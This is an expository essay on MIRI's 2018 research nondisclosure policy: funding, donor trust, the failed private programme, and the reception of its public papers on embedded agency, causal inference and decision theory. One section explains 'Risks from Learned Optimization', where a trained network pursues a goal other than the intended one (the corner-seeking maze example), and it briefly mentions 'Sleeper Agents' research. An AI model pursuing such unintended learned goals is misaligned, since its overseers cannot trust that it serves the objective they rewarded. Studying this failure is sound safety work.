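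By 2023 people were arguing about whether even research on existing methods should be public, specifically interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares praised the research but encouraged people to keep it closed once it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He guessed that the field was not yet close to that point, and that closing it at that stage would stop it growing. But if it succeeded well enough to matter, he expected it to produce serious capability gains before it made anyone safe. He wanted researchers at different organisations to form a network whose members would share freely and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

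This was more permissive than MIRI's own policy. Soares acknowledged that secrecy slowed research, described the choice as a trade-off for the researchers to settle, and said it was much more important to keep direct capabilities research private. But if researchers wait to close their research until they notice the danger, they may already have published most of the ideas that led to it.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) takes a similar middle position. It recommends that researchers decide case by case, comparing how much a result helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities, and show the riskiest work to a few trusted people first.

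The comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* were more divided. One commenter argued for publishing because very few people worked on interpretability and very many on capabilities, so new insights would help the smaller field relatively more. This commenter accepted secrecy when a researcher had a specific reason to fear a result, as some nuclear physicists had, but not because of a vague sense that physics can lead to bombs. Another replied that alignment and capabilities belong to "all one tech tree". On this view, any understanding good enough to align a network is also good enough to improve it, and people often learn which use matters more only years after publication. The disagreement closely resembles the one over MIRI's policy, and it depends on whether anyone can recognise a dangerous insight in time.

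James Payor, whom MIRI had hired in 2018, supported keeping most of this research closed. He thought people overestimated the benefits of publishing compared with sharing work in a local group. He also warned against publishing to win prestige from people working on capabilities, because they would give most of it to whatever helped them go faster. His warning conflicts with one of MIRI's earlier reasons for writing papers, to gain standing with AI researchers. An academic with students at the University of Melbourne saw the same incentives as an opportunity, arguing that academics would publish something in any case, so it was better to interest them in alignment, even if they chose topics that also had other uses.

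In a reply to Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a commenter called 1a3orn made an objection to secrecy that applies to part of MIRI's programme. 1a3orn argued that secrecy seems to do little harm if progress comes from one big insight, but that interpretability also produces tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. 1a3orn would accept AI advancing six months sooner over five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. MIRI was hoping for a conceptual insight, so secrecy should have harmed its work less than it would harm the makers of a popular tool. But MIRI was also writing software, which few outsiders could test or correct.

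There is some evidence that understanding AI can make it more powerful. *Interpretability externalities case study* examines H3, a neural network design that some safety researchers feared had come out of interpretability work. One commenter did not think the case should change anyone's mind much either way. The discussion also covered the "bitter lesson", the observation that simpler methods with more computing power usually outperform attempts to build clever structure into AI systems. That would make most theoretical insights less dangerous, though commenters listed several exceptions.

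*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, is more definite, crediting years of study of attention (the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of a text) with many fundamental improvements. The essay counts informal analysis and experiment as interpretability, which makes its claim easier to support. Both examples concern networks that engineers were already using. They show that research can prove "useful later", but a theory of ideal reasoners has much further to go before it can improve a product.

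Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* suggests another reason for a policy like MIRI's. It lists "research closure", the ability to keep important knowledge within a trustworthy group by default, among the things a project building AGI would need. An organisation that has never kept anything private may not be able to start when it finds something dangerous. But this argument concerns projects that might build AGI themselves, and it justifies practising secrecy more than withholding any particular result.

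*I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), published a few months after Soares's essay, argues that people in alignment had begun to treat slowing AI as an end in itself, even when this got in the way of making AI safe. It says they were becoming afraid to act because almost anything can be described as speeding up AI. Soares had noticed the same paralysis among MIRI's researchers in 2018 and used it to justify secrecy. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* instead treats the fear as a mistake about priorities. On this view, secrecy would relieve the fear without correcting the mistake.

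A later retrospective, *What just happened?*, describes the opposite failure, in which people at AI companies persuaded themselves that their work mainly helped alignment when it also advanced capabilities. It argues that the alignment community failed to stop the boundary between the two from eroding. If researchers are this bad at judging their own work, a case-by-case rule will allow too much to be published, which strengthens the case for withholding by default. But MIRI's staff also judged their own results, and under the policy fewer outsiders could tell them they were wrong.

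## What came of the withheld research, and what did withholding it cost?

In December 2020 Nate Soares announced that the main research programme MIRI had kept private since 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI has described that programme only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. At least one long-standing donor would not fund research that outsiders couldn't read, which is the clearest of the drawbacks Soares had predicted in 2018. This did little visible harm to MIRI's income because its largest funder gave more than before. MIRI has since turned from research to public argument, and writes most of its work for a wide audience.

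### The programme from 2018 to 2020

The private programme was an attempt to build AI on foundations other than gradient descent, and it needed engineers. MIRI aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. It hired three in 2018: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. In its 2018 review, MIRI thought it would most likely have hired six to eight by the deadline. It reported steady and significant progress, though much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development.

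MIRI's later reports were less optimistic. In December 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) included Soares's statement that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Soares could not say whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem had been too hard, or the underlying theory had been wrong. He was clearer about the decision to stop. The work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. He believed researchers should drop a slow project for one with a real chance of influencing the first AGI systems.

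In 2018 Soares gave lack of time as a reason not to explain research to outsiders. This also counts against writing up a failed project, which takes researchers away from the next one. MIRI could therefore have left the programme undescribed even if nothing in it was dangerous.

Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the abandoned research or began different experiments. Many, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and MIRI kept supporting the programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. The announcement did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to study.

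MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018, about $6 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest. It called the private programme its largest focus of those years, but the figures do not show how much of the roughly $17 million total went into it.

### What outsiders cannot check

Soares's three possible explanations have different implications for other researchers. If the theory was wrong, they should avoid it. If MIRI's engineering was at fault, a stronger team might succeed with the same theory. If the problem was too hard, a stronger team might not help much. To tell these apart, an outsider would need at least an outline of the theory and a list of what MIRI tried. MIRI has publicly described the programme's aims but has disclosed little about the theory or the attempts.

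Outsiders also can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm. A failed alignment project can still contain dangerous ideas. For example, a new training method that produced powerful systems nobody understood any better than existing ones would be a failure for MIRI, but an AI company might want it. Soares's remaining hope in the theory was another possible reason to keep it private. But the programme may equally have contained nothing that needed protecting.

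The most recent description comes from a MIRI employee who answered questions under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum around the end of 2025. The employee described a "research push of 2020/2021", an ambitious project in which many people pursued a speculative idea. The employee personally thought it had been the right bet, but said it "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

Those dates don't match the programme that began in 2017, which MIRI had stopped treating as its main work by the end of 2020. The employee may have misremembered or meant a later project. If the comment describes the 2017 programme, the policy probably withheld few results that would have been useful to other researchers or dangerous in the hands of AI companies. The main loss would then be an account of why the approach failed.

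### Open Philanthropy's grants

Soares had expected donors to find the work harder to judge. Open Philanthropy had doubted the value of MIRI's research even when it could read it, but it still increased its support.

| Awarded | Amount | Period | Average per year | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | A review of recent results, and several reasons unrelated to them |
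| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | One expert's praise for logical induction, and other grants in the field |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Earlier write-ups and a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | Earlier write-ups and a committee's votes |

The 2019 grant was in addition to the 2017 one, and its total includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November. When MIRI (2020) announced the latest award, it calculated that the award and the rest of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had wanted to cover only about half of MIRI's budget.

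Open Philanthropy gave very brief reasons for its funding in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. It wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, and that a committee had determined the amount. It repeated this explanation almost word for word in 2020. It didn't mention the nondisclosure policy either time, although MIRI had announced the policy about three months before the 2019 award.

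The funder's earlier write-ups are a weak basis for judging secret research, because the main ones predate the nondisclosure policy and cover work the funder could read. In its later explanations, the funder does not say how it judged a programme whose results MIRI was withholding.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a committee made up of Open Philanthropy staff and some trusted outside advisers. Members read material that the organisations had submitted, met to discuss it, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among several organisations. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. If three members proposed $2 million, $3 million and $7 million for an organisation, it would receive $4 million. One enthusiastic member could therefore raise a grant considerably without persuading the others. Open Philanthropy wanted this, to leave room for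 individual judgment.

Open Philanthropy also admitted that it was doing less oversight and vetting than it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations went. It did not say whether MIRI showed the committee any of the withheld research. A small donor who couldn't read MIRI's work and took the grants as a sign of its quality would have been relying on fairly weak evidence.

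### A donor who stopped giving

In December 2018, a former MIRI summer fellow who had reviewed AI safety charities every year since 2016 decided that they could not in good faith give to MIRI again without more disclosure. The donor had given for many years because few other groups would do the same research. They also mentioned that MIRI had large reserves and a bigger budget than almost any similar organisation.

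The reviewer accepted that MIRI was the kind of organisation that might need secrecy, but outsiders could not tell valuable secret research from no research. MIRI might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, or its staff might have enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. Donors who accept secrecy as an excuse can be cheated, but refusing to fund secret work gives researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas.

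As one solution, the reviewer considered having major donors read the private work and vouch for it to smaller donors, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. It would have answered much of the objection at little risk, since only a few trusted people would need to see the research.

Some of the reviewer's difficulty predated the nondisclosure policy. In 2017 MIRI listed posts on its research forum among its main achievements of the year. The reviewer considered them work in progress and decided not to assess them until MIRI turned them into papers. The reviewer also warned that outsiders might find the research increasingly hard to follow. MIRI's work became harder to judge when it gave papers less priority, and the policy then withheld much of the informal material too.

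In 2019 MIRI said publicly that its progress had been slower than expected. One reviewer gave this little weight, because organisations differ so much in how optimistically they describe themselves. This was reasonable, but within a year MIRI had given up on its main programme. MIRI's own reports were the best evidence donors had, and even a careful reader could not tell how seriously to take them.

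The policy's effect on MIRI's total income is hard to determine. In 2018 MIRI raised just over $5.1 million, 12 per cent less than in 2017. The number of donors fell by 16 per cent to 637, and the number of new donors fell by 27 per cent. But the policy was public for only the last six weeks of 2018, and a boom in cryptocurrency prices had made donations unusually high in 2017.

In the following years MIRI depended less on small donors. Open Philanthropy provided more than two-thirds of the funding MIRI reported for 2020. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, and its next one was in late 2025. A few large funders could therefore have kept MIRI's income up even if everyone else trusted it less, so its income is poor evidence that Soares was wrong to expect a loss of trust.

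When MIRI asked the public for $6 million in 2025, a commenter on the appeal raised much the same objection as the reviewer had seven years earlier. The commenter wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and spending. For projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least publish the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still running, since this would reveal little about the ideas.

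The MIRI employee replied that MIRI kept research closed for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not why it published no complete list. MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual projects without justifying each in detail, and the employee agreed that donors who wanted a specific, known product should give MIRI less. So even without secrecy, MIRI would probably not have given such donors everything they wanted.

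### Recruits, critics and researchers elsewhere

Soares had also expected the policy to make recruitment harder. MIRI nevertheless kept growing until 2020. It recruited partly through events where it could meet candidates in person. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists, which led to one full-time hire and four internships. The workshops also introduced MIRI to about ten other people who had good prospects of joining within a year. Its summer programme that year received more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places in 2017.

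Most of this recruiting happened before MIRI announced the policy, so the size of the team in 2020 is better evidence that secrecy did not prevent hiring. MIRI might still have hired more people, or different ones, if it had published more. In-person recruiting was also expensive. MIRI spent about $1 million more in 2018 than the $2.8 million it had expected, and most of the extra went to workshops, internships and a new office.

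Secrecy may also have hurt the recruits' job prospects. An engineer who joined in 2018 and left when the programme was cut back might have spent two years on work they could not show to their next employer. The problem would be worst for anyone who hoped to return to a university, because applicants for academic jobs rely heavily on their publications.

Soares had predicted that MIRI would get less useful feedback from outside, but its researchers eventually changed course on their own. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, many of them moved from Berkeley to more rural areas, where they lived and worked in small groups. According to MIRI, this led to faster feedback, experiments better aimed at the important uncertainties, and more changes of direction. The largest change was the retreat from the private programme.

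This gives some support to Soares's view that a small group can make progress without an audience. But by then the researchers had kept their work secret for about three years, and it improved in 2020 because they were in closer contact with each other. Outside critics might have found the trouble earlier, or they might have repeated the general doubts about theoretical work that Open Philanthropy's advisers raised in 2016, which did not change MIRI's mind. Without a public account of the theory, nobody can say which is more likely.

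Soares was not very worried about slowing researchers elsewhere. If the private programme produced almost nothing, he was probably right not to worry about withholding that work. But MIRI wrote in 2020 that most of the work in its other research programmes was also nondisclosed by default, and that the public part was generally unrepresentative of the whole. Scott Garrabrant had rated MIRI's public results for 2018 below his own forecasts in three of five categories, probably in part because so much had stayed private.

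Withholding work on agent foundations may have hurt other researchers more than withholding the failed attempt to replace gradient descent. People outside MIRI already understood the questions in agent foundations and could have built on unfinished results, whereas few were looking for a replacement for gradient descent. Outsiders can't tell how much was lost because they can't check what MIRI withheld.

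Soares's remaining prediction was about the social harm secrecy would cause and the time needed to administer it. These effects are the hardest to assess from outside, because they fell on people who worked at MIRI and do not appear in its budgets or published research.

### From research to public argument

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans and discussed AI risk with other researchers, but did not settle on another research programme of comparable size. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about persuading people.

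Some at MIRI were more impressed by the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they had expected to be, and the public took warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest new AI systems. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, which the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario.

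The new strategy almost reversed Soares's 2018 view that MIRI should leave outreach to others. One staff member recorded a dissent, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term. This person wanted MIRI to give technical arguments to government advisers and AI companies, and to help build more of an academic consensus about the risks. That would have required much of the academic writing MIRI had given up.

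By late 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven people, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a governance team working on how governments could control AI. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a *New York Times* bestseller. It argues that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The governance team had published a research agenda, several papers and a draft international agreement to halt superintelligence development.

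According to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". The employee answering questions there described the agent foundations team in the past tense, as a great success in its day. For 2026, MIRI planned to write less new material and help other people use its existing material to warn their own audiences. It also hoped to hire more staff and expected to spend about $8 million.

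MIRI did not withdraw the nondisclosure policy in its 2020 strategy update or its 2025 appeal. The employee described closed research as a stance MIRI had adopted years ago, without saying whether it still applied. The policy matters much less now because MIRI does little of the research it was meant to cover. It also allows release when MIRI expects a specific benefit to safety, and MIRI writes its draft agreements and public warnings for that purpose. MIRI can therefore publish most of its current work without changing the policy, which may still apply to its remaining technical research.

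## What did MIRI still make public after 2018, and who took it up?

MIRI's researchers kept publishing theory after November 2018, usually as a series of forum posts with a matching preprint. "Embedded Agency", "Risks from Learned Optimization" and "Finite Factored Sets" all appeared this way, apparently without journal or conference publication. Researchers who test the most capable AI models have still cited "Risks from Learned Optimization", so work can spread beyond the forums without going through academic venues.

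### "Embedded Agency"

In the newsletter that told readers about the nondisclosure policy, MIRI (2018) also announced that all of "Embedded Agency" was online, calling the series its new core introduction to agent foundations. The same issue linked to several new posts on decision theory and to Scott Garrabrant's exercises for people who wanted to enter the field.

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. A robot is an embedded agent because its processor and memory are physical objects in the world it is trying to predict, and they are too small to hold a complete copy of that world. Someone playing a video game is not embedded in the game. They sit outside it, could in principle know all of its rules, and never have to treat their own brain as one of the objects on the screen.

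*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) divided the resulting problems into four areas. Garrabrant had used the same areas in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) to forecast progress.

- Decision theory asks how an agent can work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take.
- Embedded world-models are an agent's models of a large and complex world that has no sharp boundary between the agent and everything else.
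- Robust delegation is the problem of building a highly capable agent that its makers can trust to act for them.
- Subsystem alignment means preventing the parts of an AI system from working at cross purposes or pursuing goals nobody intended.

A choice between a $5 note and a $10 note shows how decision theory goes wrong for an embedded agent. Suppose a program can reason about its own code and compares the notes by looking for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $10, I get $10". In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the program proved that it would take the $5, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing". That proof would lead it to the absurd choice of taking the $5, even though every step is logically valid.

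Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agency began when the Alignment Forum launched on 29 October 2018. They published it both as full text and in a hand-drawn version, and posted a lightly rewritten preprint, *Embedded Agency* (2019), the following February. They substantially updated every version in August 2020 and revised the preprint again that October. A journal would normally have asked for such changes before publication.

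### "Risks from Learned Optimization"

In its fundraising post at the end of 2018, MIRI (2018) also listed a longer paper as forthcoming, "The Inner Alignment Problem" by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant. MIRI described its other recent public results in agent foundations as small by comparison. The paper these five released in 2019 was almost certainly the same one under a new title.

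*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) brought the problem of subsystem alignment into machine learning. Training searches for settings that make a neural network score well, and the resulting network may itself search through possible plans for one that serves some goal. The paper called this "mesa-optimization" and examined when training would produce such a network and how its goal might differ from the one it was trained on.

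Suppose engineers train a network to escape from mazes whose exit is always in the top right-hand corner. A network that plans a route to the exit will get the same score as one that plans a route to the corner. If the engineers then move the exit, the corner-seeking network will still navigate skilfully, but to the corner. The engineers rewarded exactly what they wanted, so checking the reward would not have revealed the problem.

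*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* appeared section by section on the Alignment Forum from 31 May 2019. The preprint followed in June and had gone through three versions by December 2021.

The paper very probably never had a peer-reviewed version. MIRI's page for it, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, links to the preprint server arXiv, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and lists no journal, conference or workshop. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it as a preprint in its records for both Garrabrant and Hubinger. The bibliography could have missed a small workshop, but MIRI normally credits workshops on its publications list.

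Hubinger joined MIRI's staff in 2019, after an internship at OpenAI. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* he wrote that MIRI would be the most convenient place to continue his research, and that his views on AI safety had not changed. MIRI had agreed that his research agenda was "a reasonable exception" to its nondisclosure policy. He would still check his results for possible harm, but would try to publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful risk.

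Hubinger could release his results unless there was a reason to withhold them, the reverse of MIRI's usual policy. He wanted to collaborate with other safety groups and the machine-learning community, which the usual policy would have made difficult.

A commenter under his post thought exceptions like this should need little bureaucracy, and that work should be public if everyone in the research programme thinks it obviously should be. The commenter saw the policy as a way to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing, in a field where social incentives push people to declare their work safe too quickly. This reading is milder than Soares's announcement and fits MIRI's treatment of Hubinger better, but it doesn't help much when researchers disagree about what is obviously safe.

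### "Finite Factored Sets"

Garrabrant continued to post his own theory. LessWrong's index of posts on *Embedded Agency* includes several from his November 2020 series on Cartesian frames, which represent an agent's situation as a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environment's, and each cell contains the resulting world.

Garrabrant's next large project, in 2021, was about how to infer the order of events from data. In the slides for *Finite Factored Sets*, a talk hosted by the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, he wrote that he found the subject about as exciting as logical induction. He split the talk into a short part on pure combinatorics and a more philosophical main part.

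In the standard approach to causal inference, developed by Judea Pearl, researchers start with a list of variables and work out which arrows to draw between them. Garrabrant's method can also include new variables made by combining those on the list. In an invented example that shows why this can help, someone sends 1,000 binary digits over a noisy line that flips one digit in ten.

| | B is 1 | B is 0 | Total |
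|---|---|---|---|
| A is 1 | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| A is 0 | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

An analyst who sees only this table has to decide whether A or B is the digit sent. The two are correlated, but Pearl's approach can't determine which causes the other from these two variables alone. The analyst can, however, define a new variable, D, for whether the digits differ. They differ in 10 per cent of cases whether A is 1 or 0, so D is independent of A. D is not independent of B, because the digits differ in 31 per cent of cases when B is 1 and in only 3 per cent when B is 0.

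Garrabrant's theory turns this into an order in time. It describes the possible outcomes with a set of independent factors, so that choosing a value for every factor picks out exactly one outcome. A variable's "history" is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

- A and D are independent, so their histories have no factor in common.
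- B and D together determine A, so every factor in A's history must be in the history of B or D.
- None of A's factors is in D's history, so all of them are in B's.

By the same reasoning, B's history also contains all of D's, so B depends on something that A does not. A therefore comes first and is the digit sent. The argument assumes that the independence of A and D is not a coincidence. It also works only if 0s and 1s were not sent equally often. Otherwise, D would have been independent of B as well, and the table would not have shown whether A or B came first.

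The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, explained the link between finite factored sets and embedded agency. Existing models of causal inference assume that someone has already supplied the right features of the world, whereas people and AI systems have to learn them. Garrabrant (2021) filed the formal version, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, under combinatorics and probability as well as AI. The dblp bibliography lists this paper, too, as a preprint.

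### How the forums check research

MIRI had helped build a public forum for such work well before it adopted the nondisclosure policy. According to *Welcome, new contributors*, a post from March 2015, MIRI wanted the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to support mathematical collaboration on its technical agenda. Many of the early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written for LessWrong. Outsiders could submit links to their work, and the public could see a link once two members had liked it.

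That site was awkward to maintain and hard for newcomers to join, as Arnold explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. In 2018 the LessWrong team replaced it with the Alignment Forum, which also covers other approaches to alignment. Theory still had an audience there. The team asked 34 people invited to the trial version what they wanted to read, and theoretical work typical of MIRI and a university centre in Berkeley scored 4.4 out of 5, slightly above the 4.2 for machine-learning research.

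The forum's 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, describes a group of 50 to 100 members who can post without review. Everyone else can submit a post and wait a few days for a decision, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes it. The forum is likely to offer membership only after several members are excited about a person's work, so a professional alignment researcher may not qualify. One researcher worried that relying so much on trust would make the forum look like an old boys' club, and suggested that it publish acceptance rates or examples of successful track records.

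The forum's team argued in the guide that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to develop a field, but that a well-designed forum now offered more. The advantages they cited included immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", which they equated with peer review.

But votes are a poor substitute for referees. An editor asks particular people to read a paper and can refuse to publish it until the authors fix a faulty proof, whereas forum readers can vote for a post without reading the proof. A high score may mean only that people found the post interesting. Some users' votes also count for more than others'. Under Hubinger's announcement, a reader wondered whether Yudkowsky had cast the single vote that appeared to give a comment 15 points. The site's developers replied that the counter was faulty and the comment had four votes.

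Comments can provide a more serious check. Under "Embedded Agency", one reader doubted that being smaller than the world was a big problem for an agent, because its model of itself need not be a tiny image of the world. When the discussion turned to fractals, which contain perfect copies of themselves, another reader pointed out that this requires an infinite set, whereas real computers have finite memory. The first reader still trusted the authors that the problem was real, and complained only that the passage explained it badly. The exchange was public, unlike most referees' reports.

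The hard parts get checked only if someone volunteers. The writer who summarised "Finite Factored Sets" for the Alignment Newsletter posted a draft under the series and asked for someone to check the section on orthogonality, the theory's version of independence. In 2016, by contrast, an academic recruited by Open Philanthropy to review "Asymptotic Convergence" found the gap in its proof.

### Readers on and off the forums

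"Embedded Agency" became a standard text for newcomers. The 2021 guide listed it first among four recommended introductions. One reader who took this advice literally found the illustrated version a confusing way to start, but came to appreciate the series later. MIRI advised applicants for agent foundations jobs to discuss alignment problems on the two forums or in local groups. It generally hired people it had met through these channels, visits and events, so forum readers were useful to MIRI even if they never cited its work.

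Some interest came from universities. Garriga Alonso (2019) gave a talk called *Embedded Agency* at Cambridge's engineering department in January, almost a month before the preprint appeared. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, describes Demski as best known for "Embedded Agency" and gives him an h-index of 9, meaning nine of his papers have at least nine citations each. That is modest by academic standards, though the index covers all his papers and misses most of what people write on forums.

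People also built on "Finite Factored Sets", most visibly on LessWrong. One contributor to the discussion of *Using finite factored sets for causal representation* was extending the theory to infinite sets and writing up a proof about whether a computer can always carry out the inference in the finite case. Specialists in causal inference would have had to learn a new vocabulary first. Garrabrant thought that a long introduction for them might begin with Pearl's graphs and then discard them, but his draft mentioned graphs only as motivation and in the applications.

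"Risks from Learned Optimization" was taken up more in formal papers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites it, along with a forum post in which Hubinger clarified its terminology. *MISR* (2024), which tests whether leading AI models can reason about themselves in pursuit of a goal, also cites the paper, still listing it as a preprint five years after its release. These citations show that a paper can enter the research literature without being published in a journal or at a conference, but both come from work on AI safety, so they don't show that machine learning researchers in general took notice.

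All three works combined forum posts with a preprint, so their subjects better explain why one was more useful to people running experiments. Anyone training a neural network can ask whether it has learned the wrong goal, but few need a theory of how an agent reasons about its own code. Hubinger's career may also have helped. He now leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's alignment work, and MATS's *Evan Hubinger* presents the paper as his example of very theoretical research, alongside the experimental "Sleeper Agents".

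Forum posts made up a substantial part of the field's output in these years. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of alignment articles on the Alignment Forum and arXiv grew from fewer than 20 a year to more than 400. Most authors wrote fewer than five articles, while a few wrote more than 60.

Newer surveys are less suited to finding work like MIRI's. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews peer-reviewed research and leaves out preprints and forum posts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes sampling papers from four areas, none of which is agent foundations. The compiler of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 database of nearly 4,000 papers, started with about 350 papers and looked for others that cited at least three of them. This search can't find forum posts without formal reference lists, and the compiler acknowledged that such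 posts were under-represented.

The number of safety papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences has grown from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with only two of the three held so far this year. An automatic classification of titles and abstracts identified 2,328 safety papers over the whole period. It put 657 under interpretability and only 27, about 1 per cent, under agent foundations. These figures count only accepted papers, so they don't show whether reviewers reject work on agent foundations or researchers seldom submit it.

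## How did such work fare when it was submitted to journals and conferences?

Venues in philosophy, logic and learning theory have accepted papers on MIRI's questions since 2017. The closest comparison is between two papers MIRI released that year about the same new decision theory. *The Journal of Philosophy* published one, while a philosophy journal rejected the other, and a referee later publicly explained the rejected paper's problems.

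### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

Both papers defend functional decision theory (FDT), a rule for choosing between actions. Its best-known test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and she has gone by the time the agent chooses.

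Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. Agents who take one box find it full 99 per cent of the time, so on average they get 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Agents who take both find the opaque box full 1 per cent of the time, so on average they get 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an action only by what it can cause, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability q, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so a CDT agent takes both.

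EDT does badly in a different case, an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent following EDT avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion. But abstaining doesn't remove the lesion, so the agent gives up a pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer.

An agent who follows FDT takes one box and also smokes. It asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6,288 + 1,048. Anyone who imagines one giving a different answer should imagine the other doing so too. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so an agent who imagines taking both boxes should also imagine that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. A lesion contains no model of the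 agent, so the agent should imagine the same chance of cancer whether it smokes or not.

All three theories multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results. They differ in the probability they give to each possible state of the world, s, when they assess an action a.

- EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of s given that the agent does a.
- CDT uses P(s | do(a)). It sets the action to a and changes only what the action causes.
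- FDT uses P(s | do(f = a)), where f is the agent's decision function. It sets the function's output to a and changes everything that depends on that output, including accurate predictions of it.

The third formula is incomplete because it requires supposing that a mathematical function has an output other than its actual one for a given input, which is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible, and neither paper has a full theory of how to reason with one. MIRI pointed out that logical induction does not supply such a theory, because it does not determine what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true.

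### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

According to MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced "Functional Decision Theory", early drafts of that rejected paper were much longer before several rounds of feedback from philosophers. Some of the material cut from them became "Cheating Death in Damascus", which was accepted.

Soares wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher then affiliated with Rutgers and the University of Illinois. The first version was public by 18 March 2017, when MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2017). Soares and Levinstein (2017) took it to the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle that May. In its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), MIRI reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, and mentioned that a vote had once ranked the journal second in the discipline for quality. The paper appeared in the May 2020 issue (Levinstein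 and Soares, 2020), 38 months after MIRI announced the first version.

The published paper opens with cases presented as fatal to the two established theories. In the case against EDT, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. The predictor will send the owner a letter demanding $1,000 in only two situations: the house is free of termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay.

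Suppose 100 of every 1,000 houses have termites. If every owner would pay on receiving a letter, the 900 with sound houses get letters and pay $900,000 in total. If every owner would refuse, the 100 with termites get letters and nobody pays. The number of infested houses is the same either way, so paying achieves nothing. Under EDT, an owner who has received the letter should still pay, because paying would be a sign that the house is sound.

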